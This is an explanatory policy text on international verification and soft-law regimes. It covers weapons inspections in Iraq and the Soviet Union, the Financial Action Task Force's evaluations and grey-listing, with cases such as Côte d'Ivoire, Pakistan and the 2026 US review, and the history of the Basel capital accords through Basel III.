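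Iraq is a more encouraging case for inspectors. The UN inspectors who had free access to the country after the Gulf War also looked for biological weapons. Iraq told them that its plant at al-Hakam made animal feed. They grew suspicious when they traced imports of about 39 tonnes of growth medium (food for bacteria), many times what Iraq's hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents, but it admitted putting them in weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month. The inspectors did uncover a secret programme, but they needed four years, suppliers' sales records and powers that only a defeated country would accept.

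A ban on biological weapons is harder to verify than one on chemical weapons, largely because a tiny sample can quickly be grown into a stockpile. Armies used more than 100,000 tonnes of chemical agents in the First World War, and a chemical stockpile that matters in battle still needs large plants and rows of bunkers. With enough food, one milligram of bacteria that doubles every half hour becomes about a kilogram in ten hours, since twenty doublings increase it about a million times. A government could destroy its whole stock before an inspection and grow it again afterwards, so material accounts like those the IAEA keeps for plutonium would be useless for biological weapons.

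Military usefulness also differs, depending on the target and on which government is judging it. Soldiers with masks and suits can survive most gas attacks, which made it easier for the United States and Russia to give up their stockpiles. Syria kept using gas because its targets were mostly civilians and rebels without protection. American generals saw little loss in giving up biological weapons, but Soviet leaders wanted them enough to break a treaty they had just signed.

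Timing may matter more than either, since Biopreparat grew during the Cold War, while the CWC took effect six years after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Soviet government of the 1970s would probably have rejected a biological treaty with real inspections, or kept inspectors out of its army laboratories. Soviet chemists were secretly developing Novichoks while Soviet diplomats negotiated the chemical ban.

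Inspectors deserve a good deal of credit for the destruction of the declared chemical stockpiles, because they let each country see that the others were doing their share. There is much less evidence that inspectors can find a programme a determined government wants to hide, and biological programmes are harder to find. Inspectors could still have made a difference at Sverdlovsk. Under challenge inspection rules like the CWC's, a team could have reached the city within about a week of a request, interviewed doctors and mapped the victims' addresses. When American scientists did this in the early 1990s, they found that the cases lay in a narrow strip downwind of the army laboratory, which infected meat could not explain.

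## The Financial Action Task Force and terrorist financing

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. More than 200 jurisdictions (countries and places such as Hong Kong) have promised to follow these rules, even though FATF has no treaty like those that bind the states that ratify them to give up chemical and biological weapons. It also cannot fine a government, and its assessors visit a country only by invitation.

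Laundering money means disguising its criminal origin, for example by passing off drug profits as a restaurant's takings. Terrorist financing often involves money from lawful sources, such as wages or donations, and the crime lies in its intended use. Banks can spot either only if they know who their customers are. Most of FATF's rules therefore concern identifying customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious payments.

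Stopping money laundering, like eradicating smallpox, is a weakest-link problem, because a launderer needs only one country whose banks don't check where money comes from. Some of these countries lack trained police and prosecutors, while others earn fees from bank secrecy.

### From seven governments to two hundred

The leaders of the G7, seven large industrial democracies, set up the task force at their Paris summit in July 1989, mainly to deal with drug money. Eight other countries and the European Commission took part from the start. In April 1990 the task force published its Forty Recommendations, which included making it a crime to launder drug money, banning anonymous accounts and stopping bank secrecy from blocking investigations. Members reviewed one another's progress, but countries outside the task force could ignore the recommendations.

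In June 2000 FATF published a blacklist of 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories", among them the Bahamas, Liechtenstein, Israel, the Philippines and Russia. It told banks in member countries to take special care with customers from these places. It added eight more the following year. It also called for countermeasures (restrictions on doing business) against Nauru, a Pacific island that had licensed about 400 banks with no real offices there. Most of the 23 soon passed new laws, and FATF removed the last, Myanmar, in October 2006.

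The blacklist got quick results but caused a lot of resentment. Small financial centres objected that a body they could not join had judged them by rules they had not written. They also complained that its own members broke some of those rules. FATF added no more jurisdictions to the list after 2001 and relied increasingly on regional bodies, now nine in number, in which neighbouring countries evaluate one another by the same standards.

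FATF took up terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 28 September the UN Security Council ordered every UN member to make terrorist financing a crime and freeze terrorists' assets, but gave few details. At the end of October FATF held an emergency meeting in Washington and issued eight Special Recommendations, which covered freezing assets, reporting suspicious payments, identifying the senders of wire transfers and supervising informal money-transfer networks and charities. In 2004 it added a ninth, on couriers who carry cash across borders. Although FATF's standards were soft law, governments that wanted to know how to obey the Security Council's legally binding order mostly turned to them.

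FATF itself is still small. FATF (2026) lists 38 member jurisdictions, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in February 2023. Other jurisdictions take part mainly through the regional bodies. A newer scheme lets a few non-members attend meetings as guests. FATF (2025) announced that Nigeria and Jamaica would join Kenya in the scheme in October of that year. Nigeria and Kenya were both on FATF's grey list at the time.

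### How an evaluation works

FATF calls its peer reviews mutual evaluations. The assessors are officials from other countries, such as bank supervisors and prosecutors. They first compare a country's laws with each of the Forty Recommendations and give one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant, as Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains. They can do much of this work, which FATF calls technical compliance, at a desk.

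Until 2013 a country could get good grades from FATF for laws that nobody enforced. FATF then added a second set of grades for effectiveness, covering 11 "immediate outcomes". These include whether the police can find out who really owns a company, whether courts convict people who finance terrorism, and whether the state confiscates criminals' money. The assessors spend two or three weeks in the country questioning police officers, judges and bankers, and rate each outcome high, substantial, moderate or low.

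The assessors then write a draft, and the country usually disputes its grades. The plenary, the meeting of all FATF's members, adopts the report by consensus. Reviewers then compare it with reports on other countries before FATF publishes it. According to Infobae's *Mónaco, Bulgaria, Costa de Marfil y RD del Congo salen* (2026), the plenary adopted the reports on Mexico and the United States in October 2026 but delayed publication until December for this check.

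The report on Canada, published in September 2026, rated six outcomes substantial and five moderate, according to Legal 500. Canada therefore went into regular follow-up. Countries with worse ratings go into enhanced follow-up and must report more often.

Countries with the weakest evaluations go to a panel called the International Co-operation Review Group. In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, a country was sent there if it had at least six low ratings for effectiveness, or at least nine low or moderate ratings of which two or more were low. It then normally had a year to improve. In 2024 FATF decided to concentrate on its own members, on rich countries and on countries with large financial sectors, and to give the poorest countries two years to improve.

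If serious problems remain after that, the government and FATF agree on an action plan, a minister commits to it, and FATF puts the country on the grey list. The government reports on its progress up to three times a year. Once FATF judges the plan substantially complete, it sends a team to check that the reforms are working and likely to last. The plenary can then take the country off the list.

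Côte d'Ivoire went through the whole process. Its regional body adopted a critical evaluation of the country in mid-2023, and FATF listed it on 25 October 2024. allAfrica (2026) reports that the government tightened its supervision of banks, gave investigators better information on who owned companies, and opened more money laundering and terrorist financing cases. On 19 June 2026 FATF found the plan substantially complete and approved a visit. It removed the country from the list on 30 October, together with Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco.

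The process took more than three years from the evaluation and two from the listing. It gave the government a clear list of tasks and a date on which outsiders would check them. But FATF could remove Côte d'Ivoire from the list without finding that less criminal money now passed through the country's banks, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that.

### Two lists and a great many banks

FATF's current lists date from 2010. A grey-listed country has serious weaknesses but has agreed to fix them. The black list is for countries whose weaknesses FATF considers a danger to the financial system. The grey list had 22 countries in June 2026, according to an interview with Malala in *Africa* (2026). FATF removed four in October and added none, leaving 18.

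| List | Who is on it, December 2026 | What FATF asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | 18 countries | To take the weaknesses into account when judging risk |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | To make extra checks in proportion to the risk |
| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | To make extra checks and restrict business |

The grey list requires very little. National Law Review (2026) points out that FATF does not call for extra checks on every customer connected with a grey-listed country, and American rules don't require them either. The European Union is stricter. It keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which largely follows FATF's, and requires European banks to make extra checks on business with those countries.

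Grey-listing hurts a country mainly through market enforcement, in which private firms avoid the country or charge it more. A bank in Abidjan that wants to send dollars abroad usually needs an account at a bank in New York, which is called correspondent banking. The New York bank can't see the Ivorian bank's customers, but American authorities may punish it if it handles their criminal money. Canada's TD Bank, for example, failed to report promptly on more than $400 million of suspicious transactions and paid about $3.1 billion in American penalties, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026).

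A listing can change the New York bank's decision, as an invented example shows. Suppose the account earns the bank $200,000 a year and checking the payments costs $120,000. A 1 in 20,000 chance each year of a $1 billion penalty adds an expected cost of $50,000, which leaves a profit of $30,000. After the listing, the bank spends $150,000 on checks and puts the chance of a penalty at 1 in 10,000, an expected cost of $100,000. The account now loses $50,000 a year, so the bank closes it without having found anything wrong. The bank would still keep an account that earned $5 million a year after the same change. Market enforcement is therefore hardest on countries whose banks bring in little business, whatever the quality of their laws.

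### Does listing change what governments do?

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse studied whether countries listed by FATF changed their laws sooner. She recorded when countries made terrorist financing a crime in the way FATF wanted. She compared countries with similar records, because FATF lists countries with weak laws, and these have the most left to change. This comparison was possible because, from 2010, FATF considered listing countries that had done badly on at least ten of its sixteen most important recommendations, but did not list all of them. The listed countries brought their laws into line sooner.

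The comparison isn't perfect, because FATF tended to pass over eligible countries with small financial sectors, which may also have had less capable parliaments and ministries. But Thailand, one of Morse's cases, fits her explanation well. FATF listed it in 2010, and its parliament did little. In February 2012 FATF issued a harsher public warning. Thai banks, worried about their business abroad, pressed for action, and parliament passed the laws early the next year. FATF removed Thailand from the list that June.

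The financial cost of a listing is less clear. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 in an International Monetary Fund paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). Because many things affect capital flows, they used machine learning to select which of a large number of background variables to control for. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Separate estimates gave falls of 3.0 percent of GDP for direct investment, 2.9 percent for purchases of shares and bonds, and 3.6 percent for other flows such as bank loans.

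These effects are very large. Côte d'Ivoire's economy produces roughly $90 billion a year, so 7.6 percent would be nearly $7 billion. Yet in March 2025, five months after its listing, its government sold $1.75 billion of dollar bonds to foreign investors. One bond sale doesn't disprove an average, and the government might have borrowed more cheaply if FATF hadn't listed the country. But finance ministers should be careful about applying the average to their own country. Even good statistical controls may also miss a scandal or political crisis that led to both the listing and the loss of investment.

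Other studies found smaller effects or none. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions, in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016). They found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer cross-border payments but sent about as many as before. Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found no general effect of blacklisting on international bank flows in *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (2017). Some investors may even be attracted to a country with a reputation for secrecy.

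The studies measure different things over different years, so they can't show how large the effect is. That uncertainty may even help FATF, because a minister who believes that listing will cost 7.6 percent of GDP has good reason to pass a law, even if the estimate is wrong.

### Laws passed and crimes stopped

By FATF's own measure, governments have been much better at passing laws than at applying them. CoinGeek reports FATF's finding that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but the figure for effectiveness was only 21 percent. In October 2026 FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that 84 percent of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries had received a low rating, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. For newer rules, even legal compliance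 is lower. Only 51 of 149 jurisdictions largely complied with FATF's standard on cryptocurrencies by April 2026, according to CNA's *Organised crime groups move billions through crypto, global financial crime watchdog warns* (2026).

A parliament can copy a model law in a few weeks, and a foreign assessor can check it in an afternoon. But a conviction for money laundering requires a bank that notices the payment, an agency that understands the bank's report, and police and prosecutors who will take up the case. At Nigeria's airports, Malala writes, the customs service had the legal power to stop travellers with undeclared cash, but the airport authority controlled some of the equipment for finding it. The two agencies set up joint rooms for currency declarations as part of Nigeria's effort to leave the grey list, so the pressure changed practice as well as the law.

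*Global Shell Games* (2014) reports a field experiment in which Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies for clients. They were testing whether the firms would check who the client was, as FATF's standards call for. In nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for none at all. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. FATF had blacklisted several of the havens in 2000, which may be part of the reason.

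Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) gives the harshest verdict on anti-money-laundering rules. Pol uses a rough UN estimate that crime earns about $3 trillion a year, or 3.6 percent of the world's GDP. Authorities recover about $3 billion a year, so criminals keep roughly 99.9 percent. Because the rules account for only part of what the police recover, he estimates that they take less than 0.1 percent of criminal proceeds. Banks and other firms spend about $300 billion a year complying with the rules, a hundred times what authorities recover.

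Pol's numbers are open to challenge. Nobody knows what crime earns, and the UN figure comes from a handful of earlier estimates. His figure for recoveries also looks low. ABC Color reports that American authorities alone recovered more than $18 billion between 2021 and 2025, or about $3.6 billion a year. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries confiscated about 1.1 percent of criminal proceeds, more than ten times Pol's share. Even that estimate would leave criminals with almost 99 percent of their proceeds.

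A better objection is that recovered money is only one benefit. Bank records help detectives solve other crimes, and some criminals may give up a scheme because they can't move the profits. Pol counts neither benefit, but his critics haven't measured them. The benefits could well be worth more than $3 billion a year, but it is much harder to show that they are worth $300 billion.

Nobody knows how many attacks the rules on terrorist financing have prevented, and recovered money is a poor measure of their success because attacks are cheap. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the attacks of 11 September cost $400,000 to $500,000. The hijackers used ordinary American bank accounts in their own names, and their payments didn't look unusual enough to raise an alarm. The bombs on London's transport system in July 2005 cost less than £8,000. No bank could reliably pick out sums like these in advance.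 Financial controls are more useful against organisations that have to pay fighters and run camps, and for tracing an attacker's associates afterwards. The United States won 104 convictions for terrorist financing between 2021 and 2025, ABC Color reports. Its biggest case was against Lafarge, a French cement company that had paid armed groups in Syria and owed about $778 million in fines and forfeited money.

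The regime has clearly held by one of the tests, since its members stay in it. They have mostly adopted the rules on paper, but there is little evidence that the danger is lower.

### Who pays for caution

Banks often respond to the threat of penalties by dropping whole groups of customers instead of judging each customer individually, a practice called de-risking. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Low profits and bank mergers explain some of the decline.

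The losses from de-risking are greatest where people have few alternatives. In 2013 Barclays said it would close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia. Somalia had almost no working banks, and many families lived on money from relatives abroad. If legal channels close, people send cash by courier or through informal brokers, which can make terrorist financing harder for the authorities to trace.

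Charities that work in war zones have similar trouble. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American advocacy group, found that about two-thirds of American charities working abroad had problems with their banks, mostly delayed transfers, new fees or extra paperwork. The group wrote a report on the problem for FATF's latest evaluation of the United States and discussed it on the podcast AML Conversations. In June 2026 FATF changed its recommendation on terrorist sanctions to include the Security Council's humanitarian exemptions, according to Plenitude's *FATF Publishes Outcomes from June 2026 Plenary* (2026). The change removes one legal worry but doesn't make small charities' accounts more profitable for banks.

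Some governments have used the rules against their critics. FATF's original recommendation on charities described them as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists, which officials could quote to justify closing one. In December 2020, weeks before a presidential election, Uganda froze the accounts of two prominent civil society groups over alleged terrorist financing. It released the money after the vote. The same month, Türkiye passed a law on the financing of weapons of mass destruction that also let the interior minister suspend charity officials charged with terrorism offences.

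FATF deleted the phrase in 2016 and has since told governments to supervise only charities at real risk. When it grey-listed Türkiye in 2021, it urged the government to follow this advice. But FATF is much more likely to list a country for doing too little than for doing too much, so a government unsure how strict to be will probably choose a harsh law.

### Pakistan, Iran and Russia

Pakistan is the best-known case of FATF pressure on a government with ties to armed groups. In early 2018 the United States and several European countries proposed grey-listing Pakistan. China, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye resisted at first, but China and Saudi Arabia then dropped their objections, and the listing took effect that June.

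To get off FATF's grey list, Pakistan eventually had to complete 34 tasks. It had long tolerated Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. In February 2020 a Pakistani court sent him to prison for financing terrorism, his first conviction for that offence. FATF removed Pakistan from the list in October 2022. The timing strongly suggests that Saeed would not have gone to prison without the listing, though Pakistan also needed loans from the International Monetary Fund, which wanted it to complete the tasks. India doubts that Pakistan has changed very much.

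The case also damaged FATF's reputation for neutrality. In July 2021 India's foreign minister told members of his party that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. Pakistan said the remark proved India had politicised FATF. Both governments had reason to exaggerate India's influence, and Pakistan's failings were real. But such public remarks make it harder for a listed government to defend the reforms at home.

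Market enforcement has worked much less well on Iran. FATF suspended its call for countermeasures in 2016, the year after the nuclear deal, when Iran promised reforms. It restored the call in full in February 2020 because Iran had still not joined the UN treaties on terrorist financing and organised crime. Conservative Iranian politicians argued that the terrorist financing treaty would stop Iran from supporting Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. In 2025 Iran moved to join both treaties, with reservations that FATF did not accept. In October 2026 Thomson again called on all jurisdictions to apply countermeasures, according to The Tribune.

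Iran has little to gain by complying with FATF's demands. American sanctions keep most foreign banks out of the country, and those banks would stay out even if FATF took Iran off the list. Threatening a country's financial reputation works only if the country still has one to lose. Iran and FATF also disagree about what counts as terrorism, since Iran excludes groups it regards as fighting foreign occupation.

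FATF dealt with Russia differently. It had blacklisted Russia in 2000, removed it in 2002 and accepted it as a member in 2003. FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. AMLP Forum's *FATF calls for enhanced due diligence and countermeasures* notes that FATF has kept the suspension this year. Russia can't attend meetings or take part in decisions, but it must still follow the standards and it remains in its regional body. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia.

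FATF has not put Russia on either list. It suspended Russia in response to the war, while the lists are meant for countries with weak controls on illicit finance, and Russia's last evaluation, in 2019, was fairly good. Ukraine replies that Russia now evades sanctions on a huge scale and trades in arms with Iran and North Korea. A listing also needs consensus, which FATF would be unlikely to reach with China and India among its members.

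### The United States

FATF has put some of its own members on its grey list, including Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa since 2019, but never a G7 country. Its evaluation of the United States, published on 1 December 2026, tested how it judges its most powerful member.

ABC Color reports that the United States received a high or substantial rating on nine of the 11 outcomes and largely or fully met 30 of the 40 recommendations. Thomson called the American system solid and in many respects a world leader. The other two outcomes received the lowest rating. One was the supervision of businesses outside finance, because lawyers, accountants and estate agents still have no general duty to check for dirty money. The other was the ownership of companies. Pycraft (2026) notes in *FATF US evaluation 2026* that the United States also scored low on this in 2016.

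The history of that second grade is a good example of paper compliance. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest technical grade for failing to find out who owned shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide their owners. A Treasury official conceded that the criticism was correct, according to Reuters' *U.S. failing to curb money laundering by shell companies* (2016). In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. Reporting began in January 2024, and in March FATF raised the grade two steps, to largely compliant, in *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024).

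A year later the Treasury exempted all American companies, which made up more than 99 percent of those that had been required to report, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2026). Pycraft reports the assessors' estimates that the original rule would have covered 32 million companies and that the new one would reach 11,667 foreign companies a year. The Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and plans to delete the data it holds on Americans, citing privacy and the risk of data theft. FATF has lowered the grade again, to partially compliant.

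FATF put the United States in enhanced follow-up with a three-year roadmap and left it off the grey list. This was not special treatment by the thresholds of the previous round, because the United States had two low ratings, far short of the six required. But the thresholds count all outcomes equally, even though anonymous companies matter more in the United States than in a small economy, where they are mostly a domestic problem. American ones can be used to hide money from around the world in its most important financial centre.

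Even listing the United States might have had little effect. Experts told Reuters in 2016 that bad ratings were unlikely to drive investors away from the country. A bank can close its account in Abidjan, but it cannot do international business without dollars. The United States is therefore the main source of market enforcement and the country least exposed to it. In its roadmap, FATF asks the United States to end the exemption for American owners. Pycraft notes that when the Treasury announced in November that FATF had adopted the report, its headline was that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system.

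## The Basel accords on bank capital

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes soft law, as FATF does, but its standards apply to the banks themselves. Its members are 45 central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its best-known standards, the Basel accords, set minimum capital requirements for large international banks.

A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its shareholders after it paid everyone else. Suppose a bank has lent out 100, of which 92 came from depositors and 8 from shareholders. It can lose up to 8 and still repay its depositors. More capital makes a bank safer, but bankers regard it as expensive and usually want to hold less than their supervisors would like.

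### How Herstatt's failure spread

At 4 p.m. on 26 June 1974, the end of the local banking day, German officials closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a fairly small bank that had hidden large losses. It was still morning in New York, and other banks had already delivered their side of currency trades with Herstatt and were waiting for $620 million in return (Herring 2017, *International Coordination of Financial Supervision*). The New York bank that held Herstatt's accounts froze them, and the bankruptcy took more than thirty years to settle.

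The panic was much larger than the loss. Nobody knew which banks Herstatt owed money to, so lenders refused to lend to any bank that looked weak, and some could not borrow at all. Trading between dollars and German marks nearly stopped for several weeks. This is an example of systemic risk, the danger that one institution's failure will cause others to fail, including some that never dealt with it.

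The central banks of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, calmed the markets by promising emergency funds. By the end of the year they had set up the Basel Committee. Most bank supervisors had never met their foreign counterparts before its first meeting in February 1975. That year the committee agreed on how to divide the supervision of banks' foreign offices so that no bank would escape it. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which collapsed in 1991, still escaped supervision for most of its existence, partly by using different auditors for its two main subsidiaries.

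### Why one country could not act alone

Dividing up supervision did not settle how much capital banks should have. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, uses an example to show why a strict country loses business. Two banks each have assets of $100, but one has $5 of capital and the other $2.50. If shareholders demand a return of 50 percent on capital (a deliberately high figure), the first bank has to earn $2.50 and the second only $1.25, so the second can charge less for loans. A country that raises its capital requirement alone may therefore shift lending to banks with less capital elsewhere.

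After the Latin American debt crisis began in 1982, Congress wanted stronger American banks but feared that stricter rules would help their foreign competitors. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024) reports that in 1984 Paul Volcker, who chaired the Federal Reserve, suggested a common minimum for bank capital of 5 percent of assets, and the other central bank governors rejected it. When American regulators proposed their own capital rules in 1986, American banks protested. The competitors they feared most were Japanese banks, which had little capital and accounted for more than a third of international lending.

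The Americans then bypassed the committee and made a deal with Britain. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) announced it that January, citing "both prudential and competitive grounds", and expressed the hope that other countries, "notably Japan", would follow. The notice made no threat, but Tamura (2005) writes in *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* that Japanese banks feared losing access to New York and London if Japan refused. Because the deal already covered the two largest financial centres, the prospect of exclusion was serious enough to make Japan join.

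Japan won a concession. Its banks owned shares in other companies that had risen far above their purchase prices, and it wanted these unrealised gains to count as capital. In June 1987 Japanese officials showed an American delegation that the Anglo-American formula ranked Japanese banks well below American and British ones, although the rating agency Moody's gave nine Japanese banks its top grade. The Americans gave way in part, and the final accord let banks count 45 percent of such gains.

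The committee agreed on a text in December 1987 and published it in July 1988. The accord required international banks to have capital of at least 8 percent of their assets, adjusted for risk, by the end of 1992. Almost every country with international banks eventually adopted it, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*.

### A safety standard or a way to hurt Japan?

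Kapstein sees the accord as a shared safety standard that regulators reached through growing agreement about the risks, market pressure and leadership by powerful states. *Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) argues that it offered no joint gains. In their account, American politicians solved a problem at home by moving income from Japanese banks to American ones. Japan agreed, they say, only because the United States used its financial markets to make keeping the old rules impossible.

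Tamura's evidence from Japan only partly fits Oatley and Nabors's account. The Ministry of Finance had wanted stricter capital rules for years, but Japanese banks had blocked them. The ministry used the Basel talks to overcome their resistance, warning bankers that the outcome might be severe and urging them to raise capital early. John Wagster also found, in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996), that shareholders of Japanese banks gained from the events leading up to the accord, which is hard to reconcile with a transfer away from them. Oatley and Nabors explain well why Japan moved when it did, but pressure on a country's banks can serve its regulators' aims, so the pressure alone does not prove there were no joint gains.

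The concession turned out badly for Japan. American and British negotiators had objected that share prices were too volatile to rely on. By August 1992 the Tokyo stock market had fallen more than 60 percent from its peak, wiping out much of this capital just as the banks' loans were going bad. In 1998 Japanese politicians had the accounting rules changed, which raised the banks' reported capital ratios without making the banks safer.

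### Letting banks use their own models

The calculation behind the 8 percent is short:

capital required = loan × risk weight × 8%

The 1988 accord, now called Basel I, set fixed risk weights: zero for loans to the governments of rich countries, 50 percent for most home mortgages and 100 percent for loans to companies. A $100 loan to a company therefore required $8 of capital, whether the company was very safe or close to bankruptcy. Since risky companies pay more interest, banks had a reason to sell their safe loans and keep the risky ones.

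Large banks already used statistical models to estimate their risks, and regulators hoped to close this loophole by basing capital requirements on those models. In 1996 the committee let banks use models to calculate the capital required for their trading. In 2004 Basel II extended this to loans, if a bank's supervisor approved the model. The bank estimated the chance that a borrower would default within a year, and a formula from the committee turned the estimate into a risk weight. The table gives approximate results for a typical company loan of 100.

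| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 7.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 2.4 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 20% | 1.6 |

Good borrowers seldom default, so a bank has little evidence for choosing between the last two rows. Suppose it lends to 1,000 companies whose true chance of default is 1 in 1,000 a year. It should expect five defaults in five years, but if defaults are independent, it will see two or fewer about one time in eight. It could then conclude in good faith that the chance is 1 in 2,000 or less and cut its capital by a third. Real defaults cluster in recessions, so a few good years are even less informative. A bank can also deliberately choose a model that gives a lower estimate.

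The rules became very hard to check. Basel I was 27 pages long. Herring cites an estimate by Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, that a large bank might need more than 200 million calculations to work out its capital under Basel II.

The committee later had 32 banks assess the same borrowers. Its *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013) reported that the banks mostly agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk but not on how risky each one was. These differences alone could lead a bank with a true capital ratio of 10 percent to report anything from 8 to 12 percent, though most banks were closer to 10. The study attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights to real differences in their assets. The models were therefore informative, but investors could not tell from a bank's capital ratio whether it was safe or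 had underestimated its risks.

### What happened in 2008

Basel II's loan models cannot have caused most of the crisis, because European banks had only just begun to use them and the big American commercial banks were still under Basel I. Basel I's fixed weights had also failed, since banks had moved mortgages into separate companies that needed little or no capital.

But early experience with models was not encouraging. In 2004 the five largest American investment banks came under rules similar to Basel II. According to Herring, they found that they had more capital than they needed and quickly borrowed more, though he notes a dispute about how much the rule change mattered. One of them, Lehman Brothers, reported a capital ratio of about 11 percent days before it went bankrupt in September 2008.

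In Britain, the mortgage lender Northern Rock got approval for its models in June 2007 and announced a 30 percent increase in its dividend the next month, because the models had reduced the capital it had to hold. By September it had run out of short-term funding, and its depositors queued to withdraw their money. Neither accord set a minimum standard to guard against such a funding shortage.

### Basel III and its limit on models

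The committee agreed on the main parts of Basel III in 2010. The overall minimum stayed at 8 percent, but at least 4.5 percent now had to be common equity (shareholders' money and retained profits), up from 2 percent. Banks that didn't hold a further 2.5 percent had to limit their dividends and bonuses. The largest banks needed more. New liquidity rules required banks to hold enough cash, or assets they could sell quickly, to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

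Two of the new rules limit how much a bank can gain from a low estimate of its own risk. The leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3 percent of all assets, whatever their risk. The output floor, which the committee added in 2017, requires a bank to report risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5 percent of the total under standard weights, even if its own models produce a lower figure. For example, if all of a bank's loans have a standard weight of 100 percent and a modelled weight of 20 percent, the floor raises the effective weight to 72.5 percent.

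| Rule | Capital for a loan of 100 |
|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 100% | 8 |
| Bank's own model, weight of 20% | 1.6 |
| Leverage ratio of 3% | 3 |
| Output floor of 72.5% | 5.8 |

The bank has to meet all the Basel III rules at once, so it needs 5.8. It still gains from having a model, but much less than before.

### Reviews without penalties

The committee cannot force its members to apply any of this. Between 2012 and 2016 it reviewed all their rules on risk-based capital and published the results. Many governments corrected their rules during the reviews, according to the Bank for International Settlements. In 2014, however, the European Union became the only major jurisdiction the committee judged non-compliant, according to Christie's *Basel Under Siege*. One reason was that the EU let banks hold less capital against loans to small businesses, a discount it has kept. Unlike a FATF listing,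 a bad grade from the Basel Committee doesn't lead foreign banks to close accounts.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a broader job than the Basel Committee. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, set it up in April 2009 to bring together finance ministries, central banks and the bodies that write financial standards. It looks for risks that no single one of these bodies covers, reviews its members' reforms and publishes an annual list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy. It is not based on a treaty and has no power to impose penalties.

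The G20 also told the FSB to work out how such banks could fail without spreading panic. Credit Suisse, which was on the list, collapsed in March 2023 after customers withdrew their money, although its capital was well above the minimum. The Swiss authorities had prepared a plan with foreign regulators for winding it down, but chose instead to arrange a takeover by UBS, with public guarantees. The FSB later concluded that the plan could have worked, but no government has used such a plan on a bank of that size.

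### The final package in December 2026

The committee originally wanted its 2017 reforms in force by January 2022, but the United States has still not adopted them. Its regulators proposed rules in 2023 and again in March 2026 (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). The 2023 plan would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 20 percent, while the new one would cut them by about 4.8 percent, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Michael Barr, who led the earlier plan and still sits on the Federal Reserve's board, opposed the new one as a risk to the financial system. On 1 December his successor as head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

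The EU has applied most of the package since January 2025 and is phasing in the output floor until 2030. It has twice postponed the rules on trading risk, most recently to January 2027. The UK also chose January 2027 as its main start date, with another year for the rules on banks' own models of trading risk. When the British regulator announced the delay to 2027 in January 2025, it cited the competitiveness of British banks and uncertainty about American plans.

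The 1988 accord was meant to solve this problem, but now the country holding back has the largest financial market. Money and Banking's *Basel Endgame* reports that some European politicians have suggested penalties for American banks, and warns that other countries will have less reason to comply if the United States does not. A European threat to restrict market access would be less effective than the American and British one was in 1987, because European banks need dollars and access to New York.

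### Who should measure the risk

The political scientist Ranjit Lall argues that large banks captured the Basel II negotiations and won "free rein to set their own capital requirements". The usual reply is that regulators lacked the knowledge to set the requirements themselves. A large bank has records on millions of loans and staff who know the borrowers, while a supervisor has a much smaller team. Banks had also found ways around the risk weights that regulators set earlier.

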